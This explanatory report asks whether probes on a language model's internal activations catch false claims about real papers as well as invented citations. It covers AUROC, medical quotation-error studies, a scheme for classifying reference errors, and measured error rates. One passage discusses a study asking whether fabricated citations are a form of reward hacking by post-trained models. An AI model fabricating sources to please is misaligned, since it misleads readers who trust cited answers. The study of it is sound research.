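# Do a language model's internal uncertainty signals catch false claims about real entities as well as invented ones?

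## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it one fragment at a time. They sometimes write false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. For example, a model asked for a source may name a paper that doesn't exist, or it may name a real and famous paper and credit it with something the paper doesn't contain.

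As a language model writes, it computes intermediate values, and a score derived from them may rise when the model is likely to be wrong. Such a score is called an internal uncertainty signal. An entity is any named thing a user might ask about, such as a person, a place or a published paper. Several internal uncertainty signals flag invented entities very well. Do they also flag false claims about real ones?

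### One reference in four versions

Two real papers make the question concrete. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the network design on which most current language models rest. A year earlier, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, had introduced a way to speed up training by rescaling the values inside each layer of a network. Suppose a model writes one of these sentences:

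- Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer.
- Vaswani and colleagues introduced layer normalisation.
- Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*.
- Harlow and Venter introduced echo gating in *Gated Echo Layers for Sequence Models*.

Only the top sentence is true. The layer-normalisation claim is an easy mistake to make, because the Transformer applies layer normalisation after every processing step, so the paper and the term often appear together. Vaswani and colleagues credit the method to Ba and colleagues in the first entry of their reference list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio are real researchers who wrote about attention in machine translation three years before the Transformer, but they did not write this paper. Harlow, Venter and their paper are invented.

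The sentences about layer normalisation and Bahdanau both contain misattributed content, meaning a false claim, author or finding attached to a real entity. The Harlow and Venter sentence contains a fabricated citation. Researchers who study scientific publishing call the layer-normalisation mistake a quotation error, the term Baethge and Jergas (2025) use in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* when a reference does not support the author's claim.

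Citations often give a real title the wrong authors. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, annotated 423 faulty citations from real documents and traced 252 of them to a single real work. In 185 of those 252, only the authors were wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to supply a missing reference. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the author list right only 51.7% of the time. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and made-up coauthors.

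### Tokens, layers, activations and probes

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which range from a single character to a complete word. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Names often break into several tokens. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of a family of Polish models, Brzezinka (2026) counted two to eight tokens per athlete's name in the smaller models.

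The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Each layer lets every token's list draw in information from other tokens ("attention"), then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

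Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its final output. The part of the original Transformer that processes the input has six layers, each with an output of 512 numbers per token. The largest model that Brzezinka tested has 50 layers, each with an output of 4,096 numbers per token. Counting only these layer outputs, that model produces about 200,000 activations per token.

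No engineer assigned a meaning to any one of these numbers. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether some property can be read off them anyway. To build one, a researcher collects examples with known labels, say correct and incorrect statements, and runs each through the model. The researcher saves the activations at one chosen layer and one chosen token, such as the last token of a name. The simplest kind of probe then computes

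score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the saved list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the incorrect examples tend to score high and the correct ones low. The language model itself stays as it was. The researcher then tries the probe on examples that played no part in its training.

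A probe learns to detect whatever separates the two groups of labelled examples it is trained on. If one group consists of famous athletes and the other of invented ones, the probe may learn to detect whether the model recognises a name, because nothing in that training concerns the truth of any statement. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained probes on fabricated names, dates and citations rather than whole claims, because a label for a name fits neatly onto particular tokens. Their probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, so a probe can generalise beyond its labels, but how far it does so has to be measured case by case.

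### Existence, familiarity and truth

Whether a paper exists is a fact about the world. A paper is familiar to a particular model if it came up often enough in training for that model to recall facts about it. Truth is a property of sentences rather than of papers or models.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) offer a usable working definition of familiarity. They asked models for several facts about each entity in a large set of players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They found components of the activations that respond to known names and others that respond to unknown ones. The film title "12 Angry Men" activates the "known" component, while "20 Angry Men" activates the "unknown" one.

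The sentences from the example, with two more about a real paper that few people have read, come out like this for a large current model:

| Sentence | Does the paper exist? | Is it familiar to the model? | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer, credited to Vaswani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer normalisation, credited to Vaswani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
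| *Attention Is All You Need*, credited to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio | Yes | Yes | No |
| An obscure real paper, described correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same obscure paper, described wrongly | Yes | No | No |
| Echo gating, credited to Harlow and Venter | No | No | No |

Most published papers are unfamiliar to language models, because little about them appears in any training set. Brzezinka included real but unfamiliar entities in his test, such as lower-league athletes, small villages and minor writers, alongside famous and invented ones. A model can still say something true about an unfamiliar entity, because it can often infer, for example, a paper's subject from its title.

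A model can also be familiar with a reference that doesn't exist. If enough authors copied the same fabricated reference into their papers, a model would learn it like any other. This seems rare so far. Topaz and colleagues gave models 50 published passages that had contained a fabricated reference, and the models almost never reproduced it. When they fabricated a reference, it was usually a new one.

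The most important case here is when truth changes while existence and familiarity stay fixed. The Transformer claim and the layer-normalisation claim name the same famous paper, but one of them is false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give a similar example about a person. Barack Obama's name often occurs near Chicago in training text, and a model that relies on this association may write that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. The same association would help the model write a true sentence, such as that he taught law in Chicago. The small models in Brzezinka's test mostly failed in this way, identifying famous athletes correctly and then adding achievements those athletes never had, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

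The three properties are not fully independent in one case. A paper that does not exist cannot have shown anything, so any sentence that credits it with a finding makes a false attribution, even if the finding is correct. For example, "Layer normalisation shortens training, as Harlow and Venter showed" states a real fact but credits it to a paper that does not exist.

A familiarity signal tracks only whether the model recognises the entity. In the table, it would rightly flag Harlow and Venter, but it would also flag the correct description of the obscure paper, and it could not distinguish the true sentence about Vaswani and colleagues from the false one. Cheang and colleagues report that existing detectors come close to this pattern, performing much worse on errors that draw on what the model has learned about its subject.

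### Recall, false positive rate and AUROC

Statements like "much weaker" need a unit. Suppose a detector gives a suspicion score to ten references, five of them wrong and five correct:

| Reference | Score |
|---|---|
| Invented paper | 0.95 |
| Invented paper | 0.90 |
| Invented paper | 0.80 |
| Correct | 0.50 |
| False claim about a real paper | 0.40 |
| Correct | 0.35 |
| Correct | 0.30 |
| False claim about a real paper | 0.20 |
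| Correct | 0.15 |
| Correct | 0.10 |

To use the detector, someone has to choose a threshold and flag everything above it. At 0.45, the detector flags the three invented papers and one correct reference. Recall is the share of wrong items that it flags, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags, here 1 out of 5, or 20%. Catching all five errors requires a threshold below 0.20. At 0.18, recall rises to 100%, but the detector also flags three of the five correct references, which raises the false positive rate to 60%.

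AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Five wrong items and five correct ones make 25 pairs. The three invented papers score higher than all five correct references, which accounts for 15 pairs. The false claim at 0.40 scores higher than four correct references, and the one at 0.20 scores higher than two. The wrong item therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.84. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

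The detector's AUROC of 0.84 is an average over two very different results. On the invented papers alone, it ranked 15 of 15 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 1, so it would have looked perfect on a test set containing only invented papers. On the false claims about real papers, it ranked 6 of 10 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.6, which is not far above guessing. At the threshold of 0.45, it caught every invented paper and neither of the false claims about real papers.

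Brzezinka's probes separated 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 in all four models. In each model, the probes put fewer than twenty of the 1,764 possible pairs of one famous and one invented athlete in the wrong order.

### Why the answer matters

Readers rarely check references, and they trust an answer more when it has them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put questions to a chatbot and rate how far they trusted its answers. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with citations, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions. Relevant links earned more trust than random ones. But participants inspected the links in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, even though they only had to hover a mouse over a number. The experiment did not vary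 how famous a source was. Still, a machine-learning researcher who sees the Transformer paper cited for layer normalisation will recognise a real and important paper on roughly the right subject, and has little reason to look it up.

Automatic checks would not help that researcher. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five tools that check references by matching details such as title, authors, year and identifier against databases. In detecting bibliographic faults among 104 references, 33 of them problematic, RefChecker had 97% recall and a 51% false positive rate, and HalluCiteChecker had 55% recall and a 28% false positive rate. Such a tool can catch Harlow and Venter, and it can catch Bahdanau if it compares authors. The layer-normalisation sentence passes because every detail of the reference is right and the tool does not check the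 claim. Tong and colleagues also give their system only the reference, without the sentence that cites it.

In practice, models often cite real sources that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links. For the leading commercial models of early 2026, at least 94% of the links worked, but the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. The unsupported claims were not necessarily false, since the grading also counted a claim as unsupported when the page didn't address it or was unclear.

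Fetching each source and reading it against the claim would catch these errors, but it requires a retrieval and a careful reading for every reference. An internal signal would need almost no extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. If such a signal caught the layer-normalisation sentence, it would cover the errors that database checks miss. If it responded only to unfamiliar names, it would mostly duplicate a database lookup, and users who saw no warning beside a famous paper might assume that someone had checked the claim.

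## Sorting reference errors into classes a test can use

A test that compares invented papers with false claims about real ones needs a rule for sorting errors into the two groups. Medical researchers have classified human authors' reference errors since the 1980s, and a test can borrow most of their classes. Their scheme leaves out papers that do not exist, so it needs an extra step before it can be applied to a language model's output.

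### Faulty references and faulty claims

Baethge and Jergas distinguish citation errors from quotation errors. A citation error is a technical mistake in the reference itself, such as a misspelled author name or a wrong page number. A quotation error is a mismatch between a claim and the source cited for it, whether or not the claim copies the source's words. An author can misspell every name in a reference and still describe the paper correctly. The layer-normalisation sentence contains a quotation error, because its reference is correct but it misdescribes the paper.

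Researchers grade citation errors by whether a reader can still find the paper. Putterman and Lossos, in *Author, verify your references!*, called an error major if it prevented them from identifying the article. Lawson and Fosker (1999), in *Accuracy of references in psychiatric literature*, used the same label for errors that delayed their access to an article or kept them from tracing it.

The grade of a quotation error depends on how far the claim strays from the source. In an early study from 1985, De Lacey, Record and Wade called an error major if it amounted to "seriously misrepresenting or bearing no resemblance to the original source", a definition quoted in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). One of their examples concerns Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually linked to heavy drinking. Authors had written that "immediate memory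 span is intact" in these patients, but the sources they cited did not mention the condition. A minor error does not change the main point. In De Lacey and colleagues' example, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, compared the criteria used in 15 studies and found that major errors take three forms. The source may contradict the claim, be unrelated to it, or cover the right subject without supporting it. In one case, authors wrote that their human subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with poor kidney function, citing a study in which rats still had poor kidney function after their lead levels had returned to normal. Mogull's minor errors include small factual mistakes and overgeneralisations, such as reporting no link between vitamin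 A levels and cancer when the source had found no link with breast cancer specifically.

A secondary quotation cites a paper for something that paper took from elsewhere, for example a review article for the result of an experiment it summarises. Baethge and Jergas explain that many researchers count this as an error because the reader doesn't find the claim in its original form and the wrong people get the credit. Secondary quotations also contain many other errors. Mogull prefers to count them separately, since the citing authors broke a rule of procedure and nobody has checked whether the claim is wrong.

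Mogull's approach suits a test of truth better, because a secondary quotation can be true. It may differ from a major quotation error only in its verb. A sentence that mentions layer normalisation as an existing method and cites Vaswani and colleagues for it is a secondary quotation, since they took the method from Ba and colleagues. A sentence that says Vaswani and colleagues introduced it is a major quotation error.

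### How far raters agree

Two people who each accept most quotations will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed report agreement as kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.73, with a range from 0.61 to 0.96.

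That is good by the usual standards, but it still allows a lot of disagreement. Suppose two raters each reject 20 of 100 quotations, and 16 of the rejected quotations are the same. They agree on 92 quotations. Chance alone would give 68% agreement, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.75. Yet they disagree about eight of the 24 quotations that at least one of them rejected.

Most of the disagreement seems to be over less serious errors. Jergas and Baethge found only one study, by Reddy and colleagues, that reported agreement on major and minor errors separately, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26. Dividing errors into finer classes doesn't help. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had five life-science students label citations to highly cited papers as accurate or as one of seven types of error. Average kappa was 0.18 in the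 first round and 0.31 in the second. The students had to distinguish claims that oversimplify a source from claims that the source fails to substantiate, which is largely a matter of degree. Different sentences in the same source could also bear on a citation in different ways. Sarol and colleagues merged the labels into three for their main experiments with software, partly because the models had performed poorly on the finer distinctions in early trials.

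Raters also disagree about how much a reader may infer. For *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, experts judged whether publications supported claims about genetic variants in cancer, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.65. In 88% of their disagreements, one expert chose "not enough information" and the other chose a different label. For example, they differed over whether a detail had to appear explicitly in the text or could be inferred from it. Jergas and Baethge describe a similar case from earlier work, in which an author writes that psychiatrists have long debated some question and cites a few contributions to the debate. Strictly, the sentence needs a source stating that the debate has been long, but the raters accepted the citations.

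These disagreements can distort the comparison between invented papers and false claims about real ones. Showing that a paper was invented is usually much easier than showing that a real paper fails to support a claim, so the labels for false claims will contain more mistakes. Suppose that a fifth of the claims labelled false are actually true, and that every other label is right. Even a perfect detector would then score an AUROC of 1 on the invented papers but only 0.9 on the false claims, because it would rank the mislabelled fifth no better than chance against true claims.

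The safest false claims for a test are therefore ones that the source directly contradicts, like the layer-normalisation claim. Wrong numbers are also usable, even though many are classed as minor in the medical literature, because anyone can see that 42 differs from 40. Oversimplifications are better left out.

### One claim, one reference

The medical studies also differ in what they count. Of the 15 that Mogull analysed, four counted secondary quotations as errors, four reported them separately and seven did not report them. Most of the studies sampled from papers' reference lists, although authors often cite the same reference for several claims. In the four studies that gave the numbers of both quotations and references, there were 1.66 quotations per reference, and one reference had 13.

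Researchers who wanted a single verdict per reference had to choose which of its quotations to count. Of the ten studies where this mattered, four recorded the most serious error, one recorded the least serious, one used the first quotation in the text, and four did not explain their choice. A reference quoted accurately in one place and inaccurately in another could therefore pass or fail depending on the study.

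Studies of language models face the same choice. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 openly available models to test whether post-training makes them fabricate more citations. For the main analysis, Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if any of its citations was. That suits a study of how often users receive a bad answer, but answers with many citations are more likely to be counted as fabricated, and the label doesn't identify which activations to examine. The natural unit for a test of internal signals is one claim paired with one reference.

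The medical studies also differ from a test of models in which references they count. Jergas and Baethge excluded any reference so faulty that nobody could find the source, because there was nothing to compare the claim with. This rule would also exclude fabricated citations.

### A decision procedure for model output

The following procedure puts the missing check at the start. It takes one claim and one reference and asks three questions in order.

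1. **Does the work exist?** If no work matches and the reference contains details that are demonstrably false, it is a fabricated citation. If the search settles nothing, the item leaves the test.
2. **Do the details identify the work?** A reference with a wrong year or a misspelled name has a citation error, but it moves on to the next question as long as it still points to one real work. If its details point to different works, it is a mixed reference.
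3. **Does the work support the claim?** If not, the claim is a quotation error, major or minor.

A failed search does not prove that a work was invented. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) looked for hallucinated references in computing education papers and found 464 candidates. Some had suspicious author lists, and others had titles that were missing from two databases. The researchers searched for each candidate by hand, and a second reviewer checked those that remained. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches failed and it contained information they could show to be false, such as a starting page where no article in that volume begins. They did not count incomplete references whose details were correct.

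Naboulsi's study also allowed an "unverifiable" verdict, which a language model with web search gave to 188 of the 6,852 citations it rechecked. For nearly a quarter of those 188, the model's stated reasons included a website that had refused access. The verdict depends partly on publishers' paywalls, which is a good reason to drop such items rather than count them as invented.

Identifying a work requires checking its details together. Naboulsi notes that when checking American court cases, the model often stopped after a single search. One search can confirm that a case with the right name exists without confirming the cited volume and page number. Naboulsi warns that the study may therefore have undercounted fabricated legal citations.

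Some researchers treat whether a reference exists and whether its details are correct as one question. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels a reference fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year conflicts with the published record, with some tolerance for name formats and for papers that first appeared as preprints. Under that rule, the Transformer paper with the wrong conference and the paper by Harlow and Venter are both fake. This may be what a journal editor wants, but a familiarity signal should respond very differently to the two references, so a test of such a signal has to separate them. The word "minor" can also be misread. The instructions for creating faulty references in *CiteCheck* (2026) use "major" for wholly fabricated citations and put milder changes to a real reference's details in a separate category, which is unrelated to how well a source supports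 a claim.

Whether a source supports the claim it is cited for is the easiest question to leave out, because someone has to read the source to answer it. Naboulsi planned a class called "misgrounded" for real works cited in support of the wrong claim. But the checking model's instructions were to use the surrounding text only to identify the cited work, not to grade the claim. The class came out empty because of those instructions, so the result isn't evidence that the models avoided this error. Onweller and colleagues did check for support and found many unsupported claims.

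Applied to the running example, the procedure gives these results:

| Sentence | Does the work exist? | Do the details identify it? | Does it support the claim? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer, credited to Vaswani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Layer normalisation, credited to Vaswani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Major quotation error |
| *Attention Is All You Need*, credited to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio | The title does | No, title and authors point to different papers | Depends on which paper is meant | Mixed reference |
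| Echo gating, credited to Harlow and Venter | No | Not asked | Not asked | Fabricated citation |

### A real title with another paper's authors

The Bahdanau sentence is the hard one to classify. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or venue as a metadata error and counts the citation as real. The same rule covers a garbled name, such as "Sorokin" for "Socher", and an identifier that leads nowhere, provided the other details still identify one work. But Naboulsi counts a citation as fabricated if it pairs a real title with another real work's authors, or if its identifier leads to a different paper.

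This rule is defensible because Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio wrote no paper called *Attention Is All You Need*, so a reader who looks for one will not find it. The medical researchers similarly judged whether a citation error was major by whether a reader could still identify the article. Denny and colleagues also labelled a reference of this type as hallucinated. It had the title of a real 2023 paper on programming with an AI assistant, the year 2024, and three authors who had not written it and had apparently never published together.

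However, Naboulsi gives two different reasons for the rule. In one passage, the citation is fabricated because it identifies a work that doesn't exist, which groups the Bahdanau sentence with Harlow and Venter. In another, it is fabricated because it points to a different real work, which makes the sentence sound more like a misattribution. Naboulsi acknowledges that this part of the scheme is the easiest to call arbitrary.

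The rule may also treat inventing all of a paper's authors as a lesser error than naming real people who didn't write it. Topaz and colleagues found that models often give a real paper the right first author and invented coauthors. This would be a metadata error, because the title and first author still identify the paper. The instructions don't cover a real title with an entirely invented author list, but that would also be a metadata error if the title, year and venue are enough to identify the work.

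For a test of familiarity, the main objection is that the Bahdanau sentence contains nothing invented. A large model is likely to recognise both the title and the names, so a signal that responds only to unfamiliar names should not flag it. Suppose a researcher following Naboulsi's rule labels 100 citations "fabricated", 80 of them wholly invented and 20 mixed. If the signal has an AUROC of 0.99 on the invented ones and 0.60 on the mixed ones, its AUROC is about 0.91 overall. If it also scores 0.60 on false claims about real papers, the measured gap shrinks from 0.39 to 0.31 only because of how the researcher sorted the references.

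It therefore makes more sense to treat the Bahdanau sentence as misattributed content and to report mixed references separately, so that anyone who prefers Naboulsi's rule can reclassify them. This reasoning assumes that the title and the authors are both familiar to the model. If both are obscure, a familiarity signal may well flag the mixed reference, but it would probably also flag the correct one.

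Another option is to label each field of a reference separately. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) did this for the title, authors and other fields, and trained a separate probe on the activations from each. The Bahdanau reference would then have a correct title and incorrect authors. This method suits references with errors in several fields, which may be common. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that Ansari found errors in more than one field of every hallucinated citation he examined from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The claim still needs its own label, because a reference can be correct in every field and support nothing in the sentence.

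### Where the comparison with human authors breaks down

Human authors who make reference errors could usually have opened the source. Baethge and Jergas, drawing on their experience as authors and editors, attribute the errors to time pressure, misreading, and revising a manuscript without updating its references. Because so many of the errors are major, Mogull suspects that some authors never read the papers they cite. The advice to authors is therefore to read the paper itself rather than rely on its abstract or on someone else's review of it.

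None of that advice helps a model writing from memory, because it has no source to open. What it writes about a paper comes from its training, which may have included the paper, other people's descriptions of it, or neither. If many authors have misquoted a famous paper in the same way, the model may repeat their mistake, a risk that Baethge and Jergas also raise. The medical grades "major" and "minor" are also less informative here, because they measure how badly an error misleads a reader and indicate little about what went wrong inside a model. The same failure of recall could produce both the wrong patient count and the unsupported Korsakoff claim.

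A model with the document in its prompt can describe an obscure paper correctly from the text, and it can still misread a famous one. Whether it recognises the title matters much less, so a familiarity signal is little help in detecting its errors. Mixing these answers with answers from memory would make a test's results harder to interpret.

Search tools fall in between, since a model may retrieve the wrong document or none at all. Naboulsi cites Magesh and colleagues, who found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they search a database of cases before answering. A test therefore has to record, for each item, whether the model had the source in its prompt, could search for it, or was working from memory. The question of whether recognising a name can stand in for knowing the facts arises most clearly when the model works from memory.

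## How often each class of error occurs

A detector's overall score depends on the mix of errors in the test set, so the test set needs a realistic share of each class. The medical studies of quotation errors give a baseline from before language models. Error rates for references that language models generate come from newer studies and vary far more from study to study.

### Quotation errors in medical journals

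Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies of 32,074 quotations that authors published between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong:

| Class | Studies | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quotation errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major errors | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor errors | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
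| Secondary quotations | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

The lower three rows add up to 21.1%, more than the total, because different studies contributed to each row and some counted secondary quotations as minor errors.

The confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average across studies. The prediction interval gives the range in which the rate in one new study would probably fall, and it is much wider because the rates vary so much between studies. In another set of medical articles, between 50 and 460 of every 1,000 quotations might be wrong. Someone who uses 16.9% as the error rate for a particular journal could be off by a factor of about three in either direction.

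Using an error rate from the matching specialty doesn't help much. Baethge and Jergas found no significant difference in total errors between surgical and other fields, and journals with a higher impact factor had only slightly fewer errors. In the 15 studies that Mogull reanalysed, the rate ranged from 4.1% in psychiatry to 34.2% in orthopaedics, but a second orthopaedic study found 17.9%. Two journals appeared in both orthopaedic studies, and their rates hardly changed. Mogull suspects the difference between the studies came from the other journals the researchers chose.

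Baethge and Jergas also found no sign of improvement over time. Their estimate of the yearly change is close to zero, but its confidence interval is wide enough that the odds of an error could have fallen by about two-thirds between 1984 and 2022, or doubled. Since the quotations stop at 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, Baethge and Jergas suggest that theirs may be among the last estimates largely unaffected by AI.

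### Errors per quotation and errors per reference

In 2015, Jergas and Baethge put the total error rate at 25.4%. The later figure of 16.9% is lower mainly because the denominator changed.

An article often quotes the same reference more than once, so counting errors per reference gives a different rate from counting them per quotation. If an article quotes its 100 references 156 times and gets 26 of those quotations wrong, it has 26 errors per 100 references, but only 16.7% of its quotations are wrong. Many older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references and called the result a percentage.

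The 15 studies in Mogull's reanalysis found 804 errors in 3,337 references, or 24.1 errors per 100 references. Mogull estimated that those references supported 5,535 quotations, which gives an error rate of 14.5% per quotation.

Baethge and Jergas made a similar correction. For 22 of their 46 studies they had only the number of references, so they estimated the number of quotations by multiplying by 1.56, the average number of quotations per reference in the studies that reported both. When they applied the same correction to the 28 studies from 2015, the old estimate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

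The correction may go too far. It works if the original researchers checked every quotation of each reference and counted every wrong one. If they checked only one quotation per reference, the number of references was already the right denominator. If they checked several but recorded only the worst, they counted too few errors for the larger denominator.

Some evidence suggests that the imputation overcorrected. The studies with imputed denominators had an average error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the others. Undoing the imputation by multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 gives 19.8%, which removes most of the difference. In the 2015 analysis, the six studies that had counted quotations directly averaged 21.8%, though the confidence interval ran from 10.5% to 40.0%. Baethge and Jergas describe their approach as conservative. A range of 15% to 22% is easier to defend than a single figure of 16.9%.

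Estimates of major errors agree more closely. Mogull classed 64.8% of the 804 errors as major, or 9.4% of all quotations, close to Baethge and Jergas's 8.0%. Mogull's total leaves out secondary quotations, which made up another 10.4% of quotations in the seven studies that reported them. The rate of major errors is the relevant one for a test built on claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support. About one quotation in eleven or twelve is a reasonable starting point for human authors in medicine. Both reviews excluded other sciences, so the figure may not apply to machine-learning papers like those in the running example.

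### References that models write from memory

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* gives the most detailed count of models' errors. The researchers asked nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for references on 50 computer science topics. The models had no search tool. Each prompt asked for 5, 10 or 15 references in one of eight citation styles, and the models produced about 108,000 references. Software compared every field with a bibliographic database, and a language model with web search rechecked the references that failed. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

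The ranges below run from the worst model to the best:

| Field | Correct with 5 references per prompt | Correct with 15 references per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 8–20% | 3–13% |
| Title | 22–57% | 11–40% |
| Year | 26–52% | 22–41% |
| Venue | 20–40% | 13–39% |
| Identifier (DOI) | 13–55% | 6–54% |
| Whole reference | 1.1–10.5% | 0.4–8.0% |

Authors were the least accurate field for every model at every prompt length. Citation style made no measurable difference to accuracy. The first two references in an answer were the most accurate, and later ones were much worse, so a model's error rate depends partly on how many references the user requests.

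The table also gives a minimum for how often a real title came with the wrong authors. When asked for five references, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model with the most fully correct references, got 45.8% of titles right but only 16.0% of author lists. At least 29.8% of its references therefore paired a correct title with wrong authors. Wrong details on real papers are a large share of this model's output, although many of these lists may contain only one or two wrong names. The researchers did not ask the models to make claims about the papers, so these figures include no quotation errors.

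Naboulsi measured how much the prompt affects how often models fabricate citations. The main experiment used 12 open-weight models, none of which could search. Three were base models, which had learned only to predict text, and nine had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Each model answered every question four times, under different instructions. When the prompt was only the question, an estimated 34% of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation. When it also asked for at least two academic citations, the figure rose to 74%.

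Asking for citations also tends to produce longer answers, which have more room for errors. To account for this, Naboulsi included a prompt that asked for an answer of comparable length without mentioning sources. About 45% of the answers to that prompt contained a fabrication, so length explains only part of the increase. Part of the rest arises because models gave more citations when asked, and an answer with even one fabrication was counted as containing a fabrication. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, 32% of answers included any citation, compared with 68% under the plain question.

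Ordinary users would not see the 34% and 74% rates, because a third of the questions asked about works that Naboulsi had made up, which have no correct citation, and another third asked about real but rarely cited works. The labels are also imperfect. A human checked 60 citations that the pipeline had labeled fabricated and agreed on 48. In Naboulsi's preregistered analysis, which left some errors in the automatic checks uncorrected, the rate rose from 32% to 57%, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

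Both studies used fairly small models, with at most 72 billion parameters, so their rates shouldn't be taken as those of leading commercial models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises GhostCite, a benchmark of 13 models and 375,000 citations, in which the hallucination rate ranged from 14% to 95% across models. It also describes an analysis of 274,000 references from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Only 40% to 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. The real papers that a model names from memory are therefore usually famous, so any false claims it makes about them will mostly concern the kind of paper that a familiarity signal doesn't flag.

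Newer models don't necessarily fabricate less when they lack a search tool. In *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), researchers gave open-weight models mathematics problems without internet access. Models from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, cited far more works than their 2025 predecessors, and the number of fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs compared. The researchers suspect that recent training with search tools is responsible. A model that has learned to support its answers with retrieved sources may keep adding references when it can't retrieve any.

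### Models that can search

When AI systems can search the web, they rarely invent references, and most of their errors are of other kinds. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that AI systems from mid-2025 had supplied for literature reviews. Of these, 22 (3%) were fabricated, 408 (64%) were real papers with at least one wrong detail, and 211 (33%) were entirely correct. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches the web before it writes, fabricated no references and got 78% entirely right. The count excluded references that a human researcher had also found, so it probably contains fewer well-known papers than the full lists did.

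That study checked whether the references were accurate, but not whether the papers supported any claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked both, using the 4,863 citations that models with access to biomedical databases gave when answering unsettled research questions. Only 0.7% of the identifiers led nowhere. Of the citations that did lead to a paper, 15.9% didn't support the claim as judged by one language model, and 10.6% as judged by a model from a different family. No medical experts have checked either estimate.

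In one of Jeong's examples, a model wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. Under the classification used here, this is a mixed reference if the trial's name counts as part of the reference, and a major quotation error if only the identifier does. A test that uses errors like those in Jeong's examples would have to separate wrong identifiers from wrong beliefs about a paper, because the two may have different causes inside a model.

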